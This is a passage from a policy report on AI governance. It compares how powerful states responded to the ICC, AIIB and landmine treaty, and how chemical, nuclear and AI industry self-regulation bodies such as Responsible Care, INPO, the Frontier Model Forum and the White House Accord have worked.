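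Even a successful recall would apply only in Europe. The American government can do more. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. A body founded without the United States would have no comparable power over American developers. Its members would have to write its standards into their own laws and enforce them at home.

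Members could agree to bar a model from all their markets if its developer refuses testing in one of them. Washington would then have to retaliate against the whole group, but it could also offer a tariff exemption to the first member that stopped enforcing the ban.

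## How absent powers respond: indifference, pressure and rival bodies

American threats over European fines show one way a powerful state may react to rules it did not write. Other reactions have been milder, and a few much harsher. The best predictor of how harshly a state reacts is whether the body claims authority over the absent power's own people or companies, but it also matters whether a rival stands to gain influence through the body.

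| Body | Absent power | Claim over its people or companies | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Court | United States | Yes, for crimes on members' territory | Aid cuts, immunity agreements, sanctions |
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | United States | None | Urged allies to stay out, without success |
| Landmine treaty | United States | None | Stayed out, but largely stopped using the weapons |
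| Nuclear ban treaty | Nine nuclear-armed states | None | Boycott |

The response to the nuclear ban treaty came closest to indifference. In October 2020, days before the fiftieth ratification, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified the treaty and urged them to withdraw. None did, and the United States imposed no penalty. The treaty placed no obligations on American forces, so the United States could ignore it with little consequence.

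### Pressure on the International Criminal Court

In July 1998, 120 governments voted for the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, 7 voted against and 21 abstained. The United States, China and Israel were among the seven. American diplomats had helped negotiate the treaty, but they objected to the court's power to try citizens of non-member states for crimes on a member's territory. President Clinton signed the statute in 2000 without sending it to the Senate, and in May 2002 the Bush administration told the UN that the United States would not ratify it.

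Washington then tried to put Americans beyond the court's reach in several ways:

- In the Security Council, it threatened to veto peacekeeping missions. The Council responded in July 2002 by shielding peacekeepers from non-member states for a year. It renewed the exemption once, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining, and the United States gave up seeking another renewal in 2004.
- Congress passed the American Servicemembers' Protection Act in 2002. It cut off military aid to court members that would not promise to protect Americans. It also authorised the president to free any American the court detained, which earned it the nickname "Hague Invasion Act".
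- Diplomats asked governments to sign agreements not to hand over American citizens to the court. They called these "Article 98 agreements", after the clause in the Rome Statute that they relied on.

OODA Loop (2003) reported that by November 2003 the United States had 70 such agreements, 50 of them with countries among the court's roughly 90 signatories. Ribando (2006), in *Article 98 Agreements and Sanctions on U.S. Foreign Aid to Latin America*, counted 102 by July 2006.

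That total overstates how far governments yielded. Some of the agreements were with states outside the court. Human Rights Watch's *US Bilateral Immunity Agreements* (2003) reports that in June 2003 most governments that had signed an agreement had not ratified it, and that every EU member had refused to sign. Scoop's *US Govt. To Cut Military Aid to ICC Supporters* also lists Canada, New Zealand, Norway and South Africa among those that refused. Governments that signed could remain in the court, and no member left until Burundi in 2017.

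The aid cuts exempted NATO members and other close allies, such as Japan, so they fell mainly on poorer countries. About three dozen governments risked losing military aid on 1 July 2003, according to Voice of America. But the sums were often small. Twelve Latin American members lost aid because they had no such agreement in force. The year before, they had shared $4.65 million of military training for 771 people. Mexico ratified the Rome Statute in October 2005 anyway, and the United States froze $3.6 million in planned training and weapons finance. Mexico also stood to lose economic aid, worth $11.4 million in 2004.

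Money does not fully explain who signed. *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (Kelley 2007) found that American power and the threat of military sanctions persuaded some states. But many that refused emphasised the court's moral value, and states with a strong rule of law stressed that they had already made a commitment. Governments tend to give flattering reasons for their choices, but these governments gave up aid by refusing. The EU also pressed states not to sign. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, accused it of imposing an "unfair choice" on countries that wanted to join by insisting that they do nothing to weaken the court.

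The policy also had drawbacks for the United States. American commanders complained that they were losing contact with future Latin American officers, and one expert told the Senate that those officers might train in China or Russia instead. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said cutting aid to some military allies was like "shooting ourselves in the foot". Congress lifted the ban on training money in 2006 and the ban on weapons finance in 2008.

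Simmons (2009) notes in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* that more than half of the world's states joined the court within eight years of the first ratification, despite opposition from the United States, Russia, China and India.

American governments have been much friendlier to the court when it investigates other people. In 2005 the United States abstained from a Security Council vote, allowing the Council to refer atrocities in Darfur, Sudan, to the court. In 2023 the Biden administration shared evidence of Russian war crimes in Ukraine, according to The Jewish Press' *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026). This is fairly good evidence that American hostility depends on whom the court pursues. Russia's behaviour fits the same pattern. It put the court's prosecutor on a wanted list after the court issued a warrant for President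 Putin in 2023. China, whose citizens the court has never charged, has done much less against it.

### Sanctions and withdrawals since 2025

In November 2024 the court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over the war in Gaza. President Trump responded in February 2025 with an order that allowed sanctions on court officials. By October 2026 his administration had sanctioned 13 judges and prosecutors, according to Anews' *US threatens to dismantle war crimes court with sweeping sanctions* (2026).

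In July 2026 the United States widened its campaign against the International Criminal Court (ICC) and began pressing members to leave the court and stop funding it. A State Department official quoted in Africanews' *'Threat to US sovereignty': Washington launches campaign to dismantle ICC* (2026) warned that countries relying on American help could face "increased scrutiny" if they did not reject the court's authority.

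On 9 October the United States announced sanctions on the whole court, to take effect on 7 April 2027. They will freeze any assets the court has in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with it. The effect abroad may be larger. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) explains that banks and companies elsewhere may drop the court for fear of losing access to the American financial system. The court could then lose ordinary services such as banking, software and travel. The money-laundering blacklist also worked because banks were protecting themselves, but here an absent power is using that mechanism against the body.

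Human Rights Watch has urged the EU to apply its "blocking statute" here. The law is meant to protect European companies from the effects of foreign sanctions, but it might help less than its supporters hope. Many large European companies left Iran even after the EU used it in 2018 to protect trade there.

Seven countries decided to leave the court in the year to November 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026), which notes that American pressure does not explain all of the departures:

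- Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced their exit together in 2025, before the campaign to make members leave. Their military governments called the court an instrument of neocolonial repression.
- Chad is the clearest case of American influence. An American official telephoned its foreign minister on 23 July 2026 to ask it to reconsider membership, and it announced its withdrawal four days later, according to The Times of Israel's *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*.
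- Venezuela left while the court was investigating its security forces. It was also in the middle of American-backed political talks, so it had more than one reason to go.
- Tajikistan gave notice on 20 November, after twice failing to arrest Putin during visits.
- Naoero (Nauru) also decided to leave.

The seven are just under 6% of the court's members, which numbered 125 at the end of November. Hungary announced its departure in 2025, but its parliament voted to stay after a change of government. Ukraine joined in 2025. The earlier American campaign obtained far more signatures, probably because it asked less of governments, which could promise to protect Americans and still belong to the court. The current campaign is also only a few months old.

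Yet the threat to the court as a whole may win concessions that withdrawals have not. Washington wants the court's powers to cover only citizens of member states, which would end its cases against both Netanyahu and Putin. Diplomats told Reuters that members were unlikely to accept such blanket immunity (*International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, carried by Arab News). Some members were considering whether to clarify the court's powers over sitting leaders of non-member states. One proposal would exempt soldiers on international missions. Members had not agreed on any reform and had no concrete plan to amend the statute.

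Rival powers can also unite against a body they have all stayed out of. On 19 November 2026 Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and declared that state consent was of "paramount importance" and that the court must not abuse its jurisdiction. Their declaration, published by Global Times as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), applies this to "other similar bodies" too. The leaders presumably had tribunals in mind, but the principle would also rule out an AI body that imposed duties on American or Chinese companies without their governments' agreement.

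Such a body would be easier to disrupt than the court. It would probably test models on Nvidia chips, perhaps rented from an American cloud company, and sanctions could cut off access to the chips and the cloud service. Its founders might also be less united than the court's supporters. Eight American allies publicly backed the court in October, but they were defending an institution with 24 years of cases behind it.

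### The bank that American allies joined anyway

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank lends money for projects such as railways and power lines. It claims no authority over Americans, but it gave China a leading role in a field that the United States and Japan had dominated through older development banks.

Xi proposed the bank in October 2013, and 21 Asian countries, including China, signed a preliminary agreement a year later. The Obama administration urged allies to stay out, arguing that the bank might have weak environmental and governance standards. Australia and South Korea held back at first. On 12 March 2015, Britain announced that it would join, and an American official complained to the Financial Times about Britain's "constant accommodation" of China. France, Germany and Italy followed within a week. Australia and South Korea applied before the deadline for founding membership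 at the end of the month. The bank began work in January 2016 with 57 founding countries.

Washington had offered allies no comparable source of loans and contracts, and it had threatened no serious penalty for joining. Its main argument, that the bank's standards were in doubt, also gave Britain and Germany a reason to join, because they could say that they would improve the standards from inside. The deadline also encouraged countries to join, since only those that applied in time could help write the charter as founders.

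American criticism may still have influenced the bank, which hired experienced staff from older institutions and financed three of its first four projects jointly with those institutions. But China had good reason to do this anyway, because the bank needed lenders' trust.

China's AI organisation, WAICO, has not repeated this success with the G7 and EU countries. It has less money to offer them, and American technology matters more to their economies than Chinese infrastructure loans did in 2015. If WAICO's standards began to determine which AI products could be sold in Asia and Africa, European governments might want to join for the same reason Britain gave.

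### Landmines: adapting without joining

At the negotiations for the 1997 landmine treaty, the United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and a delay of several years before it had to comply. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. Even so, American forces have hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War.

The treaty was only partly responsible, since Congress had banned exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. But President Obama decided in 2014 to follow the treaty's main terms everywhere except Korea. President Trump relaxed that policy in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. International trade in the mines has nearly disappeared, and most of the fifty or so countries that once made them have stopped.

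The treaty's influence was weakest where governments thought they needed the weapons. Russia has used mines on a large scale in Ukraine since 2022. In November 2024 Biden agreed to supply American mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty.

Five countries that border Russia then left the treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but not while the departing member is at war. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. About 160 countries remain members, including Norway, which also borders Russia.

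Russia's invasion of Ukraine was enough, without direct pressure, to make neighbours leave the mine ban treaty, because they no longer thought it safe to give up a weapon Russia was using. One of them was Finland, a leader of the Nordic call on AI. Members of an AI body could likewise decide that limits on AI for cyberattack or defence were unsafe if an outsider developed it without limits. Shared testing or incident reports would be much less vulnerable, because taking part does not weaken a government's defences.

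### Two tracks for talks on cyberspace

A dissatisfied power can also start its own forum. In 2018, after UN talks on conduct in cyberspace had deadlocked, Russia proposed continuing them in a working group open to all UN members. The General Assembly approved the proposal by 119 votes to 46. It also approved an American proposal to continue the talks in another small expert group, by 138 votes to 12.

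The UN has 193 members, so at least 64 of them must have voted for both the working group and the expert group (119 + 138 − 193). These governments evidently did not think they had to choose a side. The Russian proposal had practical appeal for many of them because any government could speak in the working group, while the expert group had only 25 seats.

After the two groups reported in 2021, the United States and Russia jointly sponsored a resolution welcoming both reports. The Assembly did not renew the expert group, and a second working group continued alone until July 2025, when governments agreed on a single permanent mechanism.

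So rival forums can merge, even when their sponsors are hostile to each other. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was the first serious test of this, and the second working group survived it. But delegations spent years discussing much the same questions twice, and the permanent mechanism is still non-binding, as The Indian Express points out. Merging WAICO with a Western-led AI body would be much harder if each had inspectors, a budget and separate legal duties for developers.

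### What Washington and Beijing want for AI

At the UN in September 2026, the United States spoke out against global control of AI. Trump said in New York that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", according to The Irish Times. Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that international discussion could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance".

American officials argue that regulation would slow American companies and help China overtake them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, says that China has already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could check whether it was keeping an AI agreement, whereas compliance with Cold War nuclear agreements could be checked. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast. Trump has also argued that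 a country in the lead has no reason to open its work to the others.

The argument about verification has merit, because outsiders cannot tell what a country's chips are doing. But inspections are one of the few ways to find out, so the difficulty is also a reason to negotiate access. Trump's claim to a large lead is right about computing power, but it was much less true of model performance in March 2026.

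Some American analysts who share the concern about China argue instead that the United States should take part in international frameworks. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that China will otherwise shape them. Chinese authorities reported filing 505 proposals with two international standards bodies in 2025, many related to AI and the internet. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge a debate over whether the filings reflect real skill or an effort to maximise numbers.

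China's domestic rules suggest what Chinese influence might mean in practice. They require public AI models to reflect "core socialist values". Under one standard, developers are to sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information. Since this includes material politically inconvenient to the Communist Party, democracies have reason to be careful about which Chinese standards they accept, even when they agree with China on preventing biological or cyber attacks.

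China's stated position is more favourable to international oversight. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same Security Council meeting that the UN had an important role, and called for a global framework based on consensus "at an early date". He criticised "exclusive small circles" that force countries to choose sides. China can therefore present itself as the defender of universal rules while the United States rejects them.

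A framework based on consensus would also let China block any rule it disliked. Fu's statement did not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese companies. Before the September summit, an account linked to Chinese state media wrote that real talks could start only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. Chinese officials suspect that some American safety proposals are meant to hold China back. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China, the state-run Global Times described his plan as a "Cold War playbook".

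These positions suggest different responses to a body founded by middle powers. Washington has tolerated the institutes' network, which cannot compel companies to act. It would probably resist mandatory tests of American models, especially if the body could impose penalties. Beijing might welcome a similar body inside the UN but call it an exclusive circle if Western governments had written its rules. Inviting China to help draft the rules would weaken that objection but might also make them less strict.

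### Pax Silica and what the United States can withhold

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, which brings together countries that make or supply what AI needs, from minerals to advanced chips, and aims to make them less dependent on China. It does not oversee AI developers. Its partners include Japan, Britain and Australia. In November 2026 Trump met the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., to try to strengthen the arrangement, according to The Blaze's *Here's what Trump, Xi, and Putin agreed to in China* (2026).

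The American and Chinese coalitions may become harder to combine. In the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw the drafting of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, cites a Reuters report that the US State Department was preparing to press partners, including members of Pax Silica, to take sides in the AI competition. She also notes that every founding member of WAICO already belonged to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's infrastructure programme, so Beijing had recruited from its existing partners as well.

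Norway and Australia both work with the United States on supply chains and have signed the Nordic call. If Washington treated an oversight body as hostile and demanded that countries like these choose, they would have to weigh their place in it against access to American chips and models.

The administration showed that it was willing to restrict that access in June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible security issue. The directive led Anthropic to suspend both models. It was not a punishment for joining any oversight body, but Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told the Associated Press that it showed how vulnerable Europe and Canada would be if the United States cut them off (*French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*, SecurityWeek).

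Using this power also has drawbacks for Washington. President Macron called the directive "strictly nationalist", warned that American companies would become less valuable if they could switch off access, and promised more money for French AI. Repeated restrictions would give other countries a stronger reason to build their own models or use open-weight Chinese ones, which Washington cannot switch off.

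### A private line between the two powers

The United States has rejected global oversight but opened a channel with China. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Chinese officials said the two countries would pursue a dialogue on AI, but the two governments had made little progress by mid-September. At a second summit in Washington later that month, they agreed on a hotline to alert each other to high-risk AI incidents and planned a dedicated AI dialogue for November.

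Trump played down the agreement, saying that he and Xi "didn't spend that much time talking about it". If the November dialogue took place, its results do not appear in the Shenzhen declaration, whose four points cover UN reform, oil, the criminal court and nuclear risks but not AI. The hotline is therefore the main public result so far.

A working hotline could still be valuable. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese power company from American servers, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the US government had not ordered it. A hotline requires no inspectors and gives neither country authority over the other's companies, which is probably why both could accept it. It also makes them less reliant on an outside body to convene them in a crisis, one of the tasks the Nordic call proposed. Other governments would learn about an incident only if Washington or Beijing told them, or if the damage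 reached their own networks.

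## Bodies founded by some of the companies

A hotline between Washington and Beijing places no duties on the companies that build frontier models, but these companies can set up their own bodies without a treaty, and several have. Chemical and nuclear companies did the same after serious accidents, with very different results.

### What a company weighs

A company that joins such a body pays for tests and may release its products later, which helps any rival that stays out. In return, it may protect its reputation, strengthen its defence in court after an accident, or persuade a government that stricter rules are unnecessary. A government can regulate the company whether or not it joins.

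Suppose binding rules would cost each of two AI companies $400 million, and joining a voluntary programme would cost each $50 million. The larger company is so prominent that its membership would cut the chance of binding rules by 20 percentage points. That reduction is worth $80 million to it, so it joins. The smaller company's membership would cut the chance by only one point, worth $4 million, so it stays out and benefits from the larger company's spending.

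Competition law limits what members can do together. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that rivals could discuss safety and slowing development. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson did not name Anthropic but said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver and said the company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google.

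The legal risk depends on what the companies discuss. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 statement by US authorities gives some reassurance to companies that share technical information about cyber threats. The statement does not settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement between competitors to restrict output. A group of companies can therefore compare testing methods fairly safely, but would be wise to get government approval before limiting development.

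### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Trade associations have imposed environmental codes mainly in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy, according to a review by Nash. The American chemical industry was one of them. An accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the decade. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a new programme, Responsible Care, a condition of membership.

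King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The comparison worked like this:

1. They took each plant's yearly emissions of 246 toxic chemicals from a public register kept by the US Environmental Protection Agency.
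2. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
3. For each sector and year, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit, and compared this with what it did emit.
4. They combined the scores of each company's plants and compared how members and non-members changed from year to year.

Members tended to be larger and better known than non-members, as the example of the two AI companies would suggest. They also polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same sectors. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.8. In absolute terms, non-members' yearly rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher after 1989 than before, while members' rate rose by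 less than 2 points.

This is better evidence that the programme failed to help its members than that it made them worse. The difference in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. But none of the tests showed that members improved faster.

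Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, still fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may even have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. In that case, the programme would have put more pressure on non-members than on members.

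They attribute the poor result to weak enforcement. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no emissions levels. Using less office paper was enough to meet the requirement to reduce waste. Each company assessed itself once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association had expelled no member for poor performance, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also made it harder for competitors to punish one another.

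Such a programme attracts companies with something to hide, a problem economists call adverse selection. Once inside, they have less reason to make an effort (moral hazard), because outsiders can no longer easily tell good members from bad ones. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats both problems, along with free riding, as general difficulties for industry programmes rather than specific to the chemical industry.

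In response, the association had by 2002 replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King later concluded that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

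### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). INPO monitors operating data and sends teams to inspect plants. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls INPO's process "way more intrusive" than anything his own agency does.

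Insurance is a large part of why no nuclear operator stays out of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The federal Price-Anderson Act requires all operators to help pay for a very costly accident at any one plant. The nuclear commentator Devanney argues that this made them each other's insurers, so each had a financial interest in how the others ran their reactors. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to get. Insurers also refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

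INPO grades the plants and, at a private meeting, shows chief executives how theirs compare. An executive with a poor grade has to face colleagues who could have to pay for an accident. The chemical association also tried to shame its laggards in meetings, but its members did not face a similar expense from each other's accidents, and it had no independent inspections to identify the laggards.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can impose the penalties that INPO cannot. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, after which the commission can carry out its own inspection. In one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The commission has also given INPO part of its authority over training programmes.

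The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island. Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million, so safer operation can pay for itself. INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit for the safety record, but its share is hard to measure. Every operator joined, so nobody can compare members with outsiders, as King and Lenox did, and the government also tightened its own rules after the accident.

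The arrangement may be weaker for newcomers. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers in April 2026. Most of the nine had never built a reactor and had not seen the savings. The commission also planned fewer inspections, partly because it considered the industry's own safety culture strong. Fewer inspections could undermine INPO, whose members have always known that a regulator might act on what it found.

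### What AI companies have joined

AI companies have made several sets of promises, with different companies missing from each:

| Initiative | Companies | Notable absences | Chinese companies | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | 4 founders, 6 members by mid-2025 | xAI | None | None required |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Zhipu AI, later also MiniMax and 01.AI | None required |
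| EU code of practice, 2025 | More than 20; xAI signed one chapter | Meta | None | European Commission |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Microsoft, Amazon | None | An auditor that each company hires |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to promote safety research and develop best practices, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Applicants must prove that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and that they are committed to safety, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. Alibaba would probably meet the first requirement, but the existing members could use the second to refuse almost any applicant.

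This selectivity should keep out companies that only want the Forum's good name. It also means the Forum cannot cover every developer. Its members have not given it power to fine anyone or stop a release. It resembles the network of government safety institutes more than INPO.

Companies outside the Forum have also organised themselves. In July 2026 Nvidia, SpaceX and 35 others launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open-source security tools. Raj reports in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the founders. Microsoft belongs to both groups. But the alliance promotes open models as a means of defence, and some of its members might resist a body that wanted to restrict such models.

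The Seoul commitments reached further and are the only promises in the table that any Chinese company has made. Sixteen companies agreed to assess their most advanced models for dangers and to set thresholds at which the risks would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *AI safety institutes form network* (Hemmadi, 2024) lists Beijing's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, among the sixteen.

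The signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their safety policies. By the end of that year, 12 of the 20 had done so, according to the evaluation group METR, but none of the three Chinese signatories had. A published policy is weak evidence that a company would hold back a dangerous model, because each company chooses its own thresholds and outsiders seldom learn how close a model came to one.

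Earlier promises to the Biden White House were just as hard to follow up. In November 2024 reporters asked 16 companies whether they would keep them after the change of president, and only some explicitly said they would (FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Companies that didn't answer may still have kept their promises, and an earlier review had found progress on security testing. But a voluntary pledge seems to lose some of its force when the government that asked for it leaves office.

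The EU's code of practice differs because it is tied to a law, the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies, to give developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed in 2025. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI accepted the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright.

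The law still applies to both companies despite their refusal. Meta, for example, still has to persuade the European Commission that its own methods meet the Act's requirements. A company therefore gains much less by staying out of the code than by staying out of a purely voluntary programme. The same is true of Chinese developers that sell in the EU, none of which was on the list of signatories in August 2025.

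### The White House Accord

Meta was much more willing to sign a text that its chief executive had written. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that Mark Zuckerberg proposed and drafted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon came to the lunch but did not sign.

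The Accord asks each company for four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

- The company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
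- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the response.

This is stricter than Responsible Care in its early years, when companies assessed themselves. But the one-page text contains no penalties or timetable and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, names no common auditor or single method of testing. Six auditors could use six different standards, and each would report to a committee of the company that hired it. According to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised independent evaluation. The Accord probably changed least for them.

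The White House provided the missing timetable after a meeting on 3 December 2026. It said the six companies would form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committees meet by the same day to review compliance (The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). These dates can be used to check whether a company has done what it promised, but not to judge how good its controls are.

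In NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued in the same report that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the dangers.

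The Accord says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time". If companies believed this, they would have a reason to make the system work to avoid something stricter. But Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" the technology, which makes the threat of a law less convincing.

Of the Accord and the Paris Call, Google and Meta signed only the Accord, and Microsoft only the Paris Call. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both. Some companies may prefer promises they drafted themselves or made to their own government, just as some governments favour the declarations they host.

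### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed something closer to INPO. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. According to an article in Lawfare, its writer had suggested a body of this kind in April, and Google adopted the structure in June.

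Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes how it would work:

1. The body sets benchmarks, updates them regularly and counts any model that passes a certain level as frontier, whether it is open or closed and whatever its country of origin.
2. Developers voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for dangerous skills, deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
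3. It develops private tests of its own, so that companies cannot train their models to pass known ones.
4. Once the testing has proved reliable, passing becomes a condition of release on the American market.
5. If the dangers become serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Industry would provide most of the money for the watchdog proposed in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), so the body could become dependent on the companies. To limit their influence, Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority. He also expected companies to want the "frontier" label, because being tested would show that they mattered. That prestige might attract a start-up, but OpenAI has little need for it.

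People who seldom agree praised the plan. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, who usually opposes AI regulation, preferred it to direct government control. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) reports that the White House was soon reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

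FINRA's record is a weakness of the plan. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports complaints that FINRA favours the brokers who fund it, and a former head of enforcement said its fines were too low. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", FINRA labelled none, though a consultancy that advises on lawsuits against brokers thought at least 13 deserved it. Labelling no firms is hard to defend, even though the consultancy has an interest in finding fault.

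The comparison also makes the proposal's first stage seem stricter than it is. American law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, whereas an AI developer could initially decline to submit a model. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but called for independent audits and a clear timetable for making the system compulsory. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that Amodei's rival plan is for a federal agency that could block releases from the agency's first day.

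Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, objects to AI companies writing such plans. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published one within five weeks, and he describes the resulting institutions as "pre-designed by the regulated". His criticism applies less well to the compulsory stage, because a company that only wanted protection from regulation would be unlikely to ask for a body that could keep its products off the market. It is fairer for the early years, when the companies would help write the tests used to decide whether their models are safe.

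The body's influence outside the United States would depend on the American market. A Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to pass the tests once they became compulsory, and other governments might rely on the results, as many rely on American decisions about medicines. But Kahn points out that a government could build a dangerous model for military use without selling it. The tests also could not keep Americans from downloading a foreign open-weight model.

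### When a group grows and when it shelters its worst members

The two older programmes differ in how much a company stood to lose if expelled and in how likely it was to be caught breaking the rules. Suppose following a programme's rules costs a company $20 million a year, while joining and ignoring them costs $1 million. The programme either makes no checks, or it catches half of the companies that ignore the rules and expels them before they gain anything from membership.

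| Value of membership | Gain with no checks | Gain when half are caught |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Ignoring the rules: $9 million; following them: a loss of $10 million | Ignoring: $4 million; following: a loss of $10 million |
| $100 million | Ignoring: $99 million; following: $80 million | Ignoring: $49 million; following: $80 million |

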